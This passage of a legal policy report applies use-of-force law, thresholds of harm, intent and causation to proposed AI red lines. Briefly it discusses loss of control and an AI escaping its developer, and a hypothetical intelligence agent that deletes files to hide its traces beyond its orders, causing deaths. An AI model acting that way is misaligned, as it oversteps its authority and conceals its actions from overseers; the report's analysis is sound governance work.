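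Unlike the American laws, the EU's AI Act contains a ban that depends partly on effects. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An enforcer must therefore identify both a technique and a harm, and the link between them may be hard to prove. Most of the other prohibitions in Article 5 concern particular uses, such as scraping images from the internet to build databases of faces.

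AI companies have set their own thresholds far higher. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold is more than a hundred times California's, and because it covers economic damage, a long payment shutdown could count. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, gave similar examples of catastrophe but counted only harm that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

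OpenAI uses severe harm to choose which capabilities to track. The risk from a capability has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severity, measurability and immediacy are also among Schmitt's factors for recognising force, though nothing suggests that OpenAI took them from him. OpenAI avoids the bias against slow harms in Schmitt's list by also including risks that are irremediable but not instantaneous. It then sets its operating thresholds by what a model can do, so testers do not have to wait for casualties. A developer that applied only OpenAI's threshold for severe harm would miss many disasters that SB 53 covers, including one that killed 500 people.

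### Sorting the proposed red lines

The laws use harm mainly to decide what developers must plan for or report. The authors of the proposed red lines use it differently.

In Beijing in March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, produced an influential early list of five proposed red lines, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Its line on cyberattacks depends on the size of the loss. Under it, no system should be able to autonomously carry out attacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

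This wording resembles the scale-and-effects test, but its standard of comparison is financial loss, where the Tallinn Manual uses kinetic force. It has the same weakness, because it does not specify how large a loss is serious or how many injuries would be equivalent to it. Unlike that test, the line forbids the ability to carry out such attacks, so a system could cross it in a laboratory without causing any loss or injury. This makes the rule preventive but also harder to apply, because an inspector would have to estimate the damage from a hypothetical attack, which depends on the target and its defences.

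The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy organisation, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed its request for clear and verifiable limits with robust enforcement. The campaign gives ten examples of red lines without endorsing any of them.

In December 2025 the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, brought 76 experts from 16 countries into closed discussions in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their ideas into seven domains:

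- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety;
- loss of control;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure;
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation;
- human rights and justice.

The specific lines had notable support among participants, not full consensus.

The table sorts these documents' lines by harm, conduct and technical feature, a scheme none of the documents uses. It lists capabilities as technical features because testers can try to measure them. Some of the placements are debatable.

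| What defines a breach | IDAIS | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | The Future Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Taking actions that unduly increase a system's power | Giving AI control of nuclear launches; killing without meaningful human control; social scoring and mass surveillance; posing as a human; generating child abuse material or manipulating minors | Encouraging self-harm or violence; giving weapons instructions; colluding covertly; accessing sensitive data, hosting infrastructure or large financial services; running critical infrastructure or attacking people without human control; deciding criminal sentences; denying people a way to challenge decisions; political surveillance; concentrating personal data |
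| Technical feature | Ability to copy or improve itself without human approval; ability to deceive designers or regulators consistently | Ability to replicate or significantly improve itself without authorisation; inability to be shut down at once | Updating its own weights in real time; ability to communicate in hidden codes, generate child abuse material or launch nuclear weapons |
| A mixture | Ability to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks; substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction | Releasing uncontrolled cyber agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure; deploying systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction; using superhuman persuasion on large populations | Deploying systems able to shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens users' autonomy |
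| Harm that has occurred | None | None | None |

The empty last row is the clearest contrast with the law on force. These lists are meant to prevent the harm altogether, so they do not define a breach by harm that has already happened. Harm appears only in the mixed lines, where it mostly describes what a system could do. Even the cyber lines from Athens set no level of damage. They would keep models that can communicate in hidden codes off the market and restrict access to sensitive data and infrastructure.

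Red lines that avoid a harm threshold can still be vague. The participants in Athens noted that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. The word "unduly" in the Beijing red line on power is at least as unclear as "serious" in the Beijing red line on cyberattacks.

Governments have not adopted any of the three lists. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* aimed for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching treaty talks by the end of 2026. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries, where the same six areas of risk recurred. In July 2026 Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) urged the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance to endorse enforceable red lines, mostly on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. States had not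 reached an agreement by early December.

### What governments prohibit and what experts prefer

Existing national law gives negotiators limited help with restricting AI capabilities. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions, influential economies, including the EU, that host no frontier AI developer. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. In this report's terms, the prohibitions on uses (about 70%) are conduct rules, and only the prohibitions on outcomes (about 10%) have effects-based thresholds.

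About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. The study left out defence and national security rules, so governments may have stricter, unpublished limits.

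If a police force breaks a ban on live facial recognition, a regulator can act without finding anyone whom the cameras harmed. Schwab and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that "enforcement waits on harm" because prohibitions mostly address uses. The regulator does have to wait for the forbidden conduct, whereas a test before release might show that a system has a forbidden capability. Both kinds of enforcement require someone to detect the breach, and 56 per cent of the prohibitions do not specify how.

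The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were more willing to stop development over a capability than over an estimate of harm. The survey defined red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and experts agreed that companies should pause development and deployment after crossing one (1.27). They were neutral on strict rules, such as a ban on deployment, for risk thresholds, which combine the probability and severity of harm (0.00), mainly because estimates of risk are unreliable. They still wanted harm to inform decisions about deployment (1.22). They rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (-0.67) and preferred separate ones for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

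This is some evidence against using predicted harm to trigger an automatic prohibition, but the survey has limits. It took place in 2024, and it asked about particular kinds of threshold, which may have suggested to participants that thresholds were desirable. The experts did not think capabilities were easy to measure either. They worried about the limitations of model evaluations (1.21) almost exactly as much as about the lack of reliable risk estimates.

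## Which kinds of harm count

Anyone who defines a breach by harm has to decide which harms count. California's legislators chose deaths, serious injuries and damage to property. Governments that apply the scale-and-effects test to cyber operations mostly agree that death and destruction count, but disagree more as the damage becomes less physical.

Most governments have not published a view. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) count 36 states with a national position by the end of 2025, fewer than one in five UN members. The African Union and the European Union have also issued collective statements.

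Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch of the CCDCOE, and Karine Veersalu, a former researcher there, surveyed NATO allies' positions on the law of cyber operations as of early 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's trade news report *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, they found that 27 of the 32 allies had stated positions, and that all those who addressed force judged it by its effects rather than its means. Many allies would also weigh severe non-physical harm, including economic harm.

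Counting all 27 overstates the agreement. Ten had spoken only through the EU's declaration of November 2024, and Kasper and Veersalu caution that silence on an issue does not signal agreement. Two governments can also disagree about every operation that breaks nothing, even if both judge operations by their effects.

### Death, injury and physical damage

No state seems to dispute that killing people or destroying property through a computer can be a use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam found none that did in 2024. In the national positions that CCDCOE has collected, the United States gives the example of a nuclear meltdown, Israel a train collision after hackers reprogram the controls, and Poland a serious accident after hackers take over a passenger ship. In January 2024, the African Union's 55 members adopted a common position under which a cyber operation is force when its scale and effects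 are "comparable to those of a conventional act of violence".

There is less agreement about how much physical harm is enough. Some commentators hold that Article 2(4) covers any force, however slight, because its drafters wanted an all-inclusive ban. Buchan (2026) would exclude minor harm, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a breach has very serious legal consequences and that applying the rule to small incidents would trivialise it.

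Most governments set a higher threshold for an armed attack. Denmark's position, which appears in CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, refers to serious injury, death or significant physical damage. Finland's requires death, injury or substantial material damage, but its government considers it impossible to set a precise figure.

### Equipment that stops working

Suppose malicious code stops every signalling computer on a national railway from starting. Nobody is hurt, and technicians take two weeks to reinstall the software. A missile strike that stopped the trains for two weeks would certainly count as force, but it would also cause physical damage. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation must cause such damage to count as force.

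In its 2023 position, Ireland accepts that the stoppage may be enough. It lists "significant impairment of functionality of critical infrastructure" among the possible uses of force, reasoning that a treaty should be read in light of its purpose and that the Charter's drafters may not have foreseen such a digital world. Poland lists the deactivation of a missile defence system, which need not damage anything. Israel is more cautious and says only that there may be room to examine such cases further.

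In its 2019 position, France does not rule out classifying a cyber operation without physical effects as a use of force. The criteria include the origin of the operation, the extent of the intrusion and the nature of the target. One of its examples is financing people to carry out cyberattacks against France. This goes further than the Nicaragua judgment, in which the court held that funding rebels was not a use of force.

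Duration matters too, particularly for armed attacks. Singapore accepted in 2021, as Schmitt quotes it for the Lieber Institute, that a "sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure might be an armed attack in limited circumstances, even without physical damage. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs disagrees in *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025), saying that disruption of essential state functions is not an armed attack unless it comes with destruction, injury or death.

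The table shows, for each threshold, whether six governments think an operation can qualify if it hurts nobody and causes no physical damage.

| State | As a use of force | As an armed attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France (2019) | Possibly, depending on several criteria | Possibly, if it does considerable economic damage |
| Netherlands (2019) | Possibly, if the financial or economic impact is very serious | Notes that states have not agreed |
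| Italy (2021) | "Controversial", but including lost function "could be justified" | Possibly, if it disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Norway (2021) | Possibly, if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state | Possibly, if it disables critical infrastructure or state functions |
| Thailand (2025) | Lost function is relevant, but the example given involves physical harm | No |
| United States (2021) | The test concentrates on physical consequences | The same test |

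Italy's positions on armed attack and the use of force seem inconsistent. Any armed attack should also count as a use of force. Yet Italy lists "disruption in the functioning of critical infrastructure" under armed attack without reservation, while calling it controversial whether loss of function counts as force. Perhaps its officials had only very severe disruption in mind for armed attacks, but Italy does not explain this.

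France's position on armed attacks is also less clear than Schmitt suggests. He describes France as the first state to accept unequivocally that an armed attack need not cause physical damage or injury. The French text does refer to "considerable physical or economic damage", but its example is an infrastructure failure that could paralyse much of the country, cause technological or ecological disasters "and claim numerous victims". A lawyer could therefore argue, on a narrow reading, that victims are part of the test.

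### Deleted data and the meaning of "attack" in war

Data raises the same dispute more clearly, because deleting a file does no physical damage. Buchan thinks that altering or deleting data can count as force, because states now depend so heavily on working networks that online harm can be as damaging as physical harm. He cites the EU's 2024 declaration and the positions of New Zealand and Costa Rica to support the more general view that non-physical harm can qualify if its effects are comparable to those of a kinetic attack.

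Governments have discussed data in more detail under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. This law limits how the parties fight once a war has begun, whoever started it. It defines an "attack" as any act of violence against the adversary, even a single shot at an enemy soldier, which is a much lower threshold than that for an armed attack under Article 51.

Whether an operation counts as an attack matters because the full set of rules protecting civilians applies only to attacks. An army may not launch an attack if it expects the harm to civilians and their property to be excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule does not apply to other operations, although commanders must still take constant care to spare civilians.

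Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention the term in their positions. Twelve would apply it to at least some operations that cause no physical damage, six require physical harm, and six take no clear view. The twelve include Colombia, which published its position in 2025, and Slovenia, whose position Biggio and Kastelic date to April 2025 and Kasper and Veersalu to 2026. Fewer states have addressed whether data is an "object" that the law protects from attack. Seven say it is, Israel and Denmark say it is not, and two are undecided.

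The argument against treating data as an object is that lawyers have always understood objects to be visible and tangible. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that civilians would lose important protection if armies could freely erase medical files, tax records and bank accounts.

Biggio and Kastelic give the example of an army that plans to use malware against the control system of a power grid supplying two data centres. One runs weapons simulations for the enemy's armed forces, and the other stores civilians' social security data. If the malware is likely to start fires, both camps would call the operation an attack. If the malware will only erase data, the narrower camp would not call it an attack, so the army would not have to weigh the loss of the social security records against its military advantage. The wider camp would require the army to weigh that loss, and would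 forbid malware that spreads through civilian and military files without distinction.

However, the wider view does not always protect data. If erasing the weapons simulations would give the army the same advantage as burning down the building and would endanger fewer civilians, the army may have to erase them instead.

France treats temporary harm differently in the two bodies of law. During a war, it considers equipment attacked if the equipment stops providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. But limited or reversible effects are among its reasons for deciding that a use of force is not an armed attack. Calling an operation an attack in wartime obliges soldiers to protect civilians, whereas calling it an armed attack allows the victim state to respond with force, so it is sensible to use the first label more freely. Negotiators of AI red lines would likewise need to know what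 follows from crossing one before deciding whether a short outage or a deleted database should count. A duty to report an incident can have a much lower threshold than a right to shut down another country's data centre.

### Economic damage

The Dutch government said in 2019 that it could not rule out that a cyber operation with a "very serious financial or economic impact" would be a use of force. Norway goes a little further and gives sabotage of a state's banking system as an example of what may qualify. Finland left open whether the collapse of a financial system could be an armed attack, but added that any interpretation should respect the Charter's purpose of preventing escalation.

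Buchan argues that economic harm cannot be force, because Article 2(4) exists to stop states from using violence against each other and only a few states read it more broadly. He would deal with economic harm under the rules on sovereignty and non-intervention. The 1945 vote against including economic pressure in the ban supports his view. If severity were all that mattered, it would also be hard to explain why sanctions and asset freezes, which can do enormous damage, are not force.

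The opposing case is that the type of harm is a poor guide to its severity. A month without working banks could hurt far more people than the demolition of a government warehouse, which most lawyers would readily call force. Schmitt reports from his own conversations that officials in many states think severity matters more than the type of harm for self-defence. This evidence is anecdotal, and most of the officials' governments have not said so publicly.

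Buchan's alternative also depends on disputed rules. The United Kingdom regards sovereignty as a guiding principle rather than a rule that a state can breach. In its updated 2025 position, New Zealand holds that sovereignty does not prohibit every cyber activity that has effects on another state's territory, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Non-intervention requires coercion, and an attacker who wrecks a banking system out of malice, without demanding anything, may not be coercing anyone. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs avoids this problem by holding that coercion requires neither a demand nor an intention to compel, but states are still discussing what coercion means.

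The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Buchan accepts that impairing computer systems can be force. The five-day shutdown of a payment system could therefore count as force under his approach, since the payment computers stopped working. His objection matters most where attackers cause a financial crash without disabling anything, for instance by spreading a false report that a large bank is insolvent. He seems right about that case, because a ban on violence that also covered damaging rumours would cover a good deal of ordinary propaganda.

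### AI harms with and without a physical comparison

Nobody seems to have sorted AI harms in this way, so the comparisons that follow are inferences. Some are easy. If an AI system disables a power grid in midwinter and people freeze to death, the comparison is with bombing the power stations. If a system helps someone make and release a pathogen, the comparison is with a biological attack. Both comparisons show that the harm is grave enough to count, but they do not settle who is responsible for it.

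Other AI harms fall into the disputed middle, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital network and deleting patient records, or a group of trading systems crashing a market. A treaty that banned AI systems from causing "harm comparable to an armed attack" would raise the same disputes as cyber operations. Norway and Thailand could both sign it and then disagree about whether a long outage that killed nobody had violated it.

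The comparison fails for mass manipulation. The closest physical equivalent to a chatbot that changes millions of people's political beliefs is probably an aircraft dropping leaflets, and international law presumes that propaganda is lawful. The scale-and-effects test would therefore not classify the manipulation as force, however many people it reached. NATO's members treat tampering with elections as a possible breach of the rule against intervention. But tampering usually means interfering with the electoral process, and a chatbot can persuade voters without altering the voter rolls, ballots or count.

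Loss of human control over an AI system is harder still, because the system may not have hurt anyone or broken anything when control is lost, and may never do so. The best comparison may be with loss of territory. An army can occupy a town without firing a shot, and the UN General Assembly's 1974 list of acts of aggression includes military occupation. Germany also lists serious territorial incursions among the factors relevant to an armed attack. On this view, losing control is an injury in itself, even if the occupier does no further harm.

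Buchan disagrees even about troops, arguing that sending armed forces into another state is not a use of force if they harm nothing, though it may be an unlawful *threat* of force. He reads Article 2(4) as concerned with effects, and the 1974 list as defining aggression for the Security Council's powers, not for the ban on force. His argument is consistent, but it means that an effects-based threshold can fail to cover a bloodless invasion. That result is hard to accept when an army invades, and it would be just as hard to accept if an AI system escaped its developer without causing harm.

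A border marks where a state's control is supposed to end, so observers can tell when foreign troops have crossed it. A red line on loss of control would need an equivalent, such as a list of the computers the developer has authorised the system to run on.

### Proving and measuring the harm

Participants in the Athens Roundtable's discussions in London wanted to restrict manipulation, but struggled with how to prove that it was "material", or large enough to matter.

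A chatbot could sway enough voters to decide an election and still be hard to catch. Suppose it persuades one voter in a hundred to switch from one party to another, in an electorate of 20 million. Those 200,000 votes could decide a close election, but an opinion poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a one-point shift could easily be chance. Asking the voters would not help much either, since people often do not know what changed their minds, and a successful manipulator would try to stop them from finding out.

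The company that runs the chatbot could get better evidence by giving a random half of its users a different version and comparing how the two groups intended to vote. With a million people in each group, a difference of one percentage point would be unmistakable. An outside inspector could not run this experiment without the company's cooperation, so the company would hold the evidence of a breach and have the most reason to withhold it.

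Drafters who want a workable threshold may respond by counting only what they can measure, usually deaths and money. But measurability is not the only consideration. SB 53 does not count lost share value as property damage, even though it is one of the easiest losses to measure. The legislators presumably left it out because share prices fall for many reasons, and one disappointing product launch can reduce a large company's market value by a billion dollars.

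Manipulation and loss of control pose the reverse problem. The harm may be very serious, but it has no agreed unit, so it counts as zero under a threshold expressed in deaths and dollars, even if nobody has decided that it is unimportant. Developers may also spend less on preventing harms that the threshold leaves out, since they have less legal reason to.

A drafter could set a limit on a measurable proxy for the harm, such as the number of people a persuasive system reaches. An inspector could check that figure, but a system that gave ten million people accurate information about where to vote would also exceed the limit. To exclude that system, the drafter would have to specify forbidden methods of persuasion, such as impersonating a voter's friends or concealing who is paying for the messages. The line would then depend on conduct, and an inspector could enforce it without knowing how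 many votes had changed.

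## Intention, causation and foreseeable harm

A threshold of harm needs a rule that connects the harm to somebody. If a power station explodes an hour after a foreign intelligence agency broke into its network, enough people may die to cross any threshold, but investigators still have to decide whether the agency caused the deaths. Missiles rarely raise this problem, because whoever fires one usually means to destroy something, and the cause of the damage is obvious. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not mention intent or causation, and until recently lawyers had little reason to supply rules for either.

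Buchan's article on AI and the ban on force is mostly about what happens when a system does something that neither its developers nor its operators intended. A system trained on poor data can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, and one that keeps learning after release can pick up behaviour that nobody saw in testing. Developers often cannot explain how a system reaches its decisions, so they may wrongly believe they can predict those decisions. Outsiders can also corrupt a system's training data, jam its signals or disguise the objects it is meant to detect.

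### Three meanings of intent

Most writers on the law of force think that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it uses force intentionally. Buchan separates three things this could mean:

- Under *specific intent*, the state must mean to hit a particular target and must actually hit it.
- Under *hostile intent*, it must mean to use force against a particular state, but it may hit the wrong target there.
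- Under *general intent*, it must mean to use force against somebody, and it is responsible wherever the force lands.

He rejects all three and argues that a state is responsible even without fault, as long as its conduct caused the harm. The table applies each view to four mishaps. The last column assumes that the state's conduct caused the harm and that this kind of harm counts as force.

| What country A does | Specific intent | Hostile intent | General intent | No fault required |
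| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aims at a radar station in B and hits a school in B | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Aims at B and hits C | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Spies on B's network and accidentally wipes its data | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Loses control of a faulty launcher, which fires a missile into B | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |

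Most of the few scholars who have examined the question closely favour requiring hostile intent, which would excuse country A in the last three rows. Those rows include most of the AI accidents that worry Buchan. Hostile intent still covers some unwanted results, because a state counts as intending force if it knows that its operation is virtually certain to result in force.

### The case for requiring intent

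Buchan attributes the intent requirement chiefly to Olivier Corten, Christian Henderson and Erin Pobjie. He may overstate the view of Pobjie, whose *Prohibited Force* (2024) concludes that hostile or coercive intent is an "indicative element" of a use of force. That sounds more like evidence than a strict condition.

One argument for requiring intention comes from the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". Pursuing a policy implies intention, so if Article 2(4) of the UN Charter derives from the pact, it may carry the same requirement. Buchan replies that the Charter bans force, which is much broader than war, so the pact is a poor guide to the Charter's meaning.

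Henderson relies on the rule against intervention, which requires coercion, and he considers "unintentional coercion" a misnomer. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice described force as a particularly obvious form of coercive intervention, so perhaps force must be intentional too. Buchan answers that the rule against force separated from the rule against intervention long ago. Force often coerces its victim, but a state can also commit violence without trying to coerce anyone.

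A third argument is based on threats. A state cannot threaten force without showing an intention to use it, and the Charter bans threats and uses of force in the same sentence. Buchan does not think that this gives the two bans the same conditions. Pobjie's chapter *Elements of ‘Use of Force’* shows that the conditions for an unlawful threat are themselves disputed, because scholars disagree about whether it has to be coercive. Nikolas Stürchler gives the example of a state so determined to go to war that it no longer wants anybody to comply with its demands. He regards its threats as unlawful even though they coerce nobody.

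The most contested argument comes from an accident in May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's intervention in Yugoslavia because its crew had outdated maps. Several Chinese nationals died. China complained that the United States had violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law, but did not specifically accuse it of breaching the ban on force. Henderson infers that the ban did not apply, because the Americans had no hostile intent towards China.

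Buchan reads the Security Council debate differently. China said that NATO had to take responsibility "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said that the bombing violated the Charter. He takes this as support for responsibility without fault, but he acknowledges two other explanations. One is that the Americans did intend to use force against somebody. The other is that they may have been negligent, since the embassy had moved in 1996 and map revisions in 1997 and 1998 had missed the move. We can't tell from the debate which explanation is right, because China could have condemned the bombing under any of them. Iran's argument after the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 fits negligence better. Iran said that the crew's gross negligence made the act unlawful even if they had misidentified the aircraft.

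Governments' recent positions on cyber operations are better evidence for Buchan's view. None of them makes intent or negligence a condition of a breach. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that a state intended or should reasonably have expected, and the African Union refers to "expected" effects. This evidence favours Buchan but does not settle the matter, because the United States listed intent among the relevant factors in 2012, and a government that leaves intent out of a paper on cyber operations has not necessarily rejected it for missiles.

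His practical argument is stronger. It is hard to prove what a state intended, and Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, points out that a test of intention may depend on information that does not exist. With AI, a government may never have intended the attack, and investigators could read every order it gave without finding one that told the system to attack. An AI red line that required intent would also miss the accidents it most needs to cover, such as a system escaping from a developer who wanted to contain it.

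### Factual causation

Without a fault requirement, causation has to limit what a state is responsible for. Causation is separate from attribution, which concerns whether the conduct was the state's. If a state's air force launches a drone, the launch is attributed to the state, and causation then determines which later events the state is responsible for.

International courts usually begin with the "but for" test, under which a state is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Deploying an AI system nearly always meets this test. If a drone crashes in a storm, misidentifies a face or attacks the wrong building because an enemy has tricked it, the harm would not have happened if nobody had launched it.

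The but-for test fails when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose three states separately attack the same military communications system, and any one of the attacks would have disabled it. Each state can correctly say that the system would have failed without its attack, so under the test none of the attacks is a factual cause. Some national legal systems avoid this result by treating an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Buchan finds little sign that international courts have adopted this approach.

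AI could make harms with shared causes more common. Several governments might send copies of the same commercial AI agent into the same network in the same week. California's SB 53 may deal with shared causes more easily, because it requires only that a developer "materially contribute" to a catastrophe.

### Three tests of legal causation

The but-for test also includes too much. The harm would not have happened if a careers adviser had steered the drone's designer into a different career, but nobody would hold the adviser responsible. Courts therefore use a second test, called legal causation, to decide where responsibility stops. They developed three versions of this test, mainly in cases about compensation, and lawyers now use them to decide whether a state has used force.

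#### Directness

In the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007, the International Court of Justice required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between a state's wrongdoing and the injury. Norway and the Tallinn Manual both treat directness as an important indicator of force. On a strict reading, directness means that the harm has to follow in a single step.

A strict directness test is easy to apply, but it leaves out much of the harm that cyber operations do. *The International Law Protections against Cyber Operations Targeting the Healthcare Sector* (2023), a study from the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC), compares these operations to a naval blockade that starves a population. The ships do not "directly" kill anyone, so the test would exclude the deaths. It would also exclude the death of a patient whose treatment stopped because attackers had locked the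 hospital's computers.

#### Proximity

The United States has said since 2012 that a cyber operation is force if it "proximately" results in death, injury or significant destruction. A proximity test can include indirect harm if it is close enough to the act, but it is difficult to decide what counts as close enough. Urs (2023), in *The Causal Question in the Application of the Law*, objects that the test allows arbitrary distinctions and gives governments little idea of where the limits are.

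Legal sources define proximity differently, and a government could satisfy one definition and fail another. ELAC treats proximity as closeness in space and time. Pobjie's *Elements of ‘Use of Force’* excludes elapsed time, because some of the worst effects of a nuclear weapon are delayed, and counts the intermediate steps instead. That makes proximity almost the same as directness. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided claims arising from the two countries' war, treated foreseeability as an essential part of proximity.

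#### Reasonable foreseeability

Under the third test, a state is responsible for effects that a reasonable state in its position would have expected in the ordinary course of events. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union use similar wording. Buchan, Urs and ELAC all prefer this test, arguing that it covers indirect harm and that a government can apply it before an operation begins. Their views are not fully independent, since Urs co-wrote the ELAC study and Buchan draws on both Urs and ELAC.

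Foreseeability differs from negligence. A careful state can still be responsible if it should have realised that its precautions would not be enough.

The test's obvious weakness is that it does not specify how likely the harm has to be. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing". Buchan answers that the test is limited because it is objective, but a reasonable state would still need to know whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing somebody is enough.

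ELAC gives a more detailed answer. Merely raising the risk of death is not enough, and other likely causes can narrow what a state should have expected. But the state need only foresee the class of harm, such as deaths among patients, not the particular death. In 2020 a ransomware attack in Düsseldorf forced a hospital to turn away a woman with an aortic aneurysm, who later died. The attackers could not have known about her, but they could have expected an attack on emergency services to kill or injure someone.

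The study finds it harder to show that death or injury was a foreseeable result of WannaCry, because the ransomware reached hospitals only incidentally. WannaCry spread indiscriminately in 2017 and caused Britain's National Health Service to cancel more than 19,000 appointments and procedures. The study's view seems too generous, because anyone who releases a program that spreads from network to network should expect it to reach a hospital eventually. Buchan would hold a state responsible for unintended attacks in other countries if the state was not reasonably confident about where its AI software could spread. The disagreement matters for AI because a runaway agent may resemble WannaCry more than a targeted attack on one hospital.

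ELAC also drops the requirement of factual causation for cyber operations. If somebody died and the death was foreseeable, nobody would have to prove that the operation caused it. This helps when the evidence is poor, but it goes too far. If doctors established that the woman in Düsseldorf would have died even in the nearest hospital, the attackers would still have endangered her, but it would be wrong to say that they killed her.

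### An agent that deletes what it should copy

Suppose country A's intelligence service sends an AI agent into a server belonging to country B's health ministry, with orders to copy the files and leave. The agent works out that it will leave traces, so it deletes the files to hide them. Hospitals in country C also keep their patient records on that server. Over the next four days, their doctors prescribe drugs without being able to check for allergies, and three patients die.

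If Article 2(4) requires intent of any of the three kinds, A has not used force, because it only meant to spy. If A can be responsible without fault, the result depends on causation. The but-for test is easily met for the deleted files, and it is also met for the deaths if the records would have warned the doctors.

A *directness* test would cover the deletion if lawyers treat the agent as A's tool. A might argue that the agent's own decision intervened, but accepting this would excuse almost anything an autonomous system did. The test would not cover the deaths, because a missing record, a prescription and an allergic reaction came between them and the deletion. A would therefore be responsible only for B's lost data, which some governments would not count as force, and C would have no claim for the three deaths.

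*Proximity* also covers the deletion. The deaths happened four days later in another country, after several doctors had made their own decisions. Under the American wording, a judge could include or exclude the deaths.

*Reasonable foreseeability* depends on what a competent intelligence service would have known. If earlier versions of the agent had deleted files to hide their activity, A should have expected this one to do the same. Patient deaths were a foreseeable class of harm if A should have known that the server held C's hospital records, perhaps because the agent had sent back a list of folders on its first day. A might reply that C's hospitals should have kept copies, but a failure to keep backups is common enough to be foreseeable too. If C's arrangement with B was secret, A would probably not be responsible for the deaths.

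C's best chance of a remedy is to argue that the harm was foreseeable, but C would need evidence of what A's service knew about the agent and the server, and most of that evidence would be in A's files.

### Systems that nobody can predict

Buchan addresses part of this difficulty by arguing that a state that deploys an AI system without adequate training and testing can reasonably foresee almost any harm that results, so ignorance is no defence. For example, a state that flies a surveillance drone into a forecast storm, without knowing whether it can stay airborne, is responsible if the drone crashes into a village. The state is not responsible if the forecast was good but the weather turned freakishly bad.

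Buchan raises the case of software that is supposed to copy data but deletes it on its own instead. He thought that systems which develop their own attacks were still in the future, but that view is out of date, because in 2026 Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. He thinks that states should not deploy such systems unless they are reasonably confident about what the systems will do, and that states which deploy them without that confidence should be responsible for any force that results.

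ELAC also starts from the limited knowledge of cyber operations' effects but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that fewer of those effects may be foreseeable. Buchan's rule gives better incentives, since a state could otherwise reduce its responsibility by not looking for problems. But he stretches the word "foreseeable", because being unable to rule out that a system will attack a hospital is different from expecting it to.

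The stretch is larger if adequate testing is impossible. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a workshop of legal scholars, some with operational and technical experience. They warned that the behavior of malware that uses generative AI to rewrite its own code may be hard to foresee, and that current tests often cannot make operators much more confident that an AI system is reliable. If no test can provide reasonable confidence, Buchan's rule makes a state responsible for nearly everything its least predictable systems do. He says he wants to avoid strict liability, but his rule comes close to imposing it for these systems. That may be the right rule for an AI red line. If so, its drafters should state it explicitly, because governments that agreed to answer only for "foreseeable" harm could later dispute it.

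Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, gives states more credit for taking precautions than Buchan does. When a state lawfully defends itself, unintended damage to a third state's networks would still be an unlawful use of force. But a state that takes all feasible precautions should get some leeway if its response does more harm than strict proportionality allows. These precautions include mapping an adversary's network in advance, using a second system to monitor the first, helping to repair the damage, and regularly reviewing the system's performance. Margulies presents this duty of care partly as a proposal rather than settled law. Under Buchan's approach, precautions help a state only if they make the harm unexpected. Compliance with Margulies's version would be easier to check, since an inspector can find out whether a second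 system was running without deciding what a reasonable state would have predicted.

### When somebody else interferes

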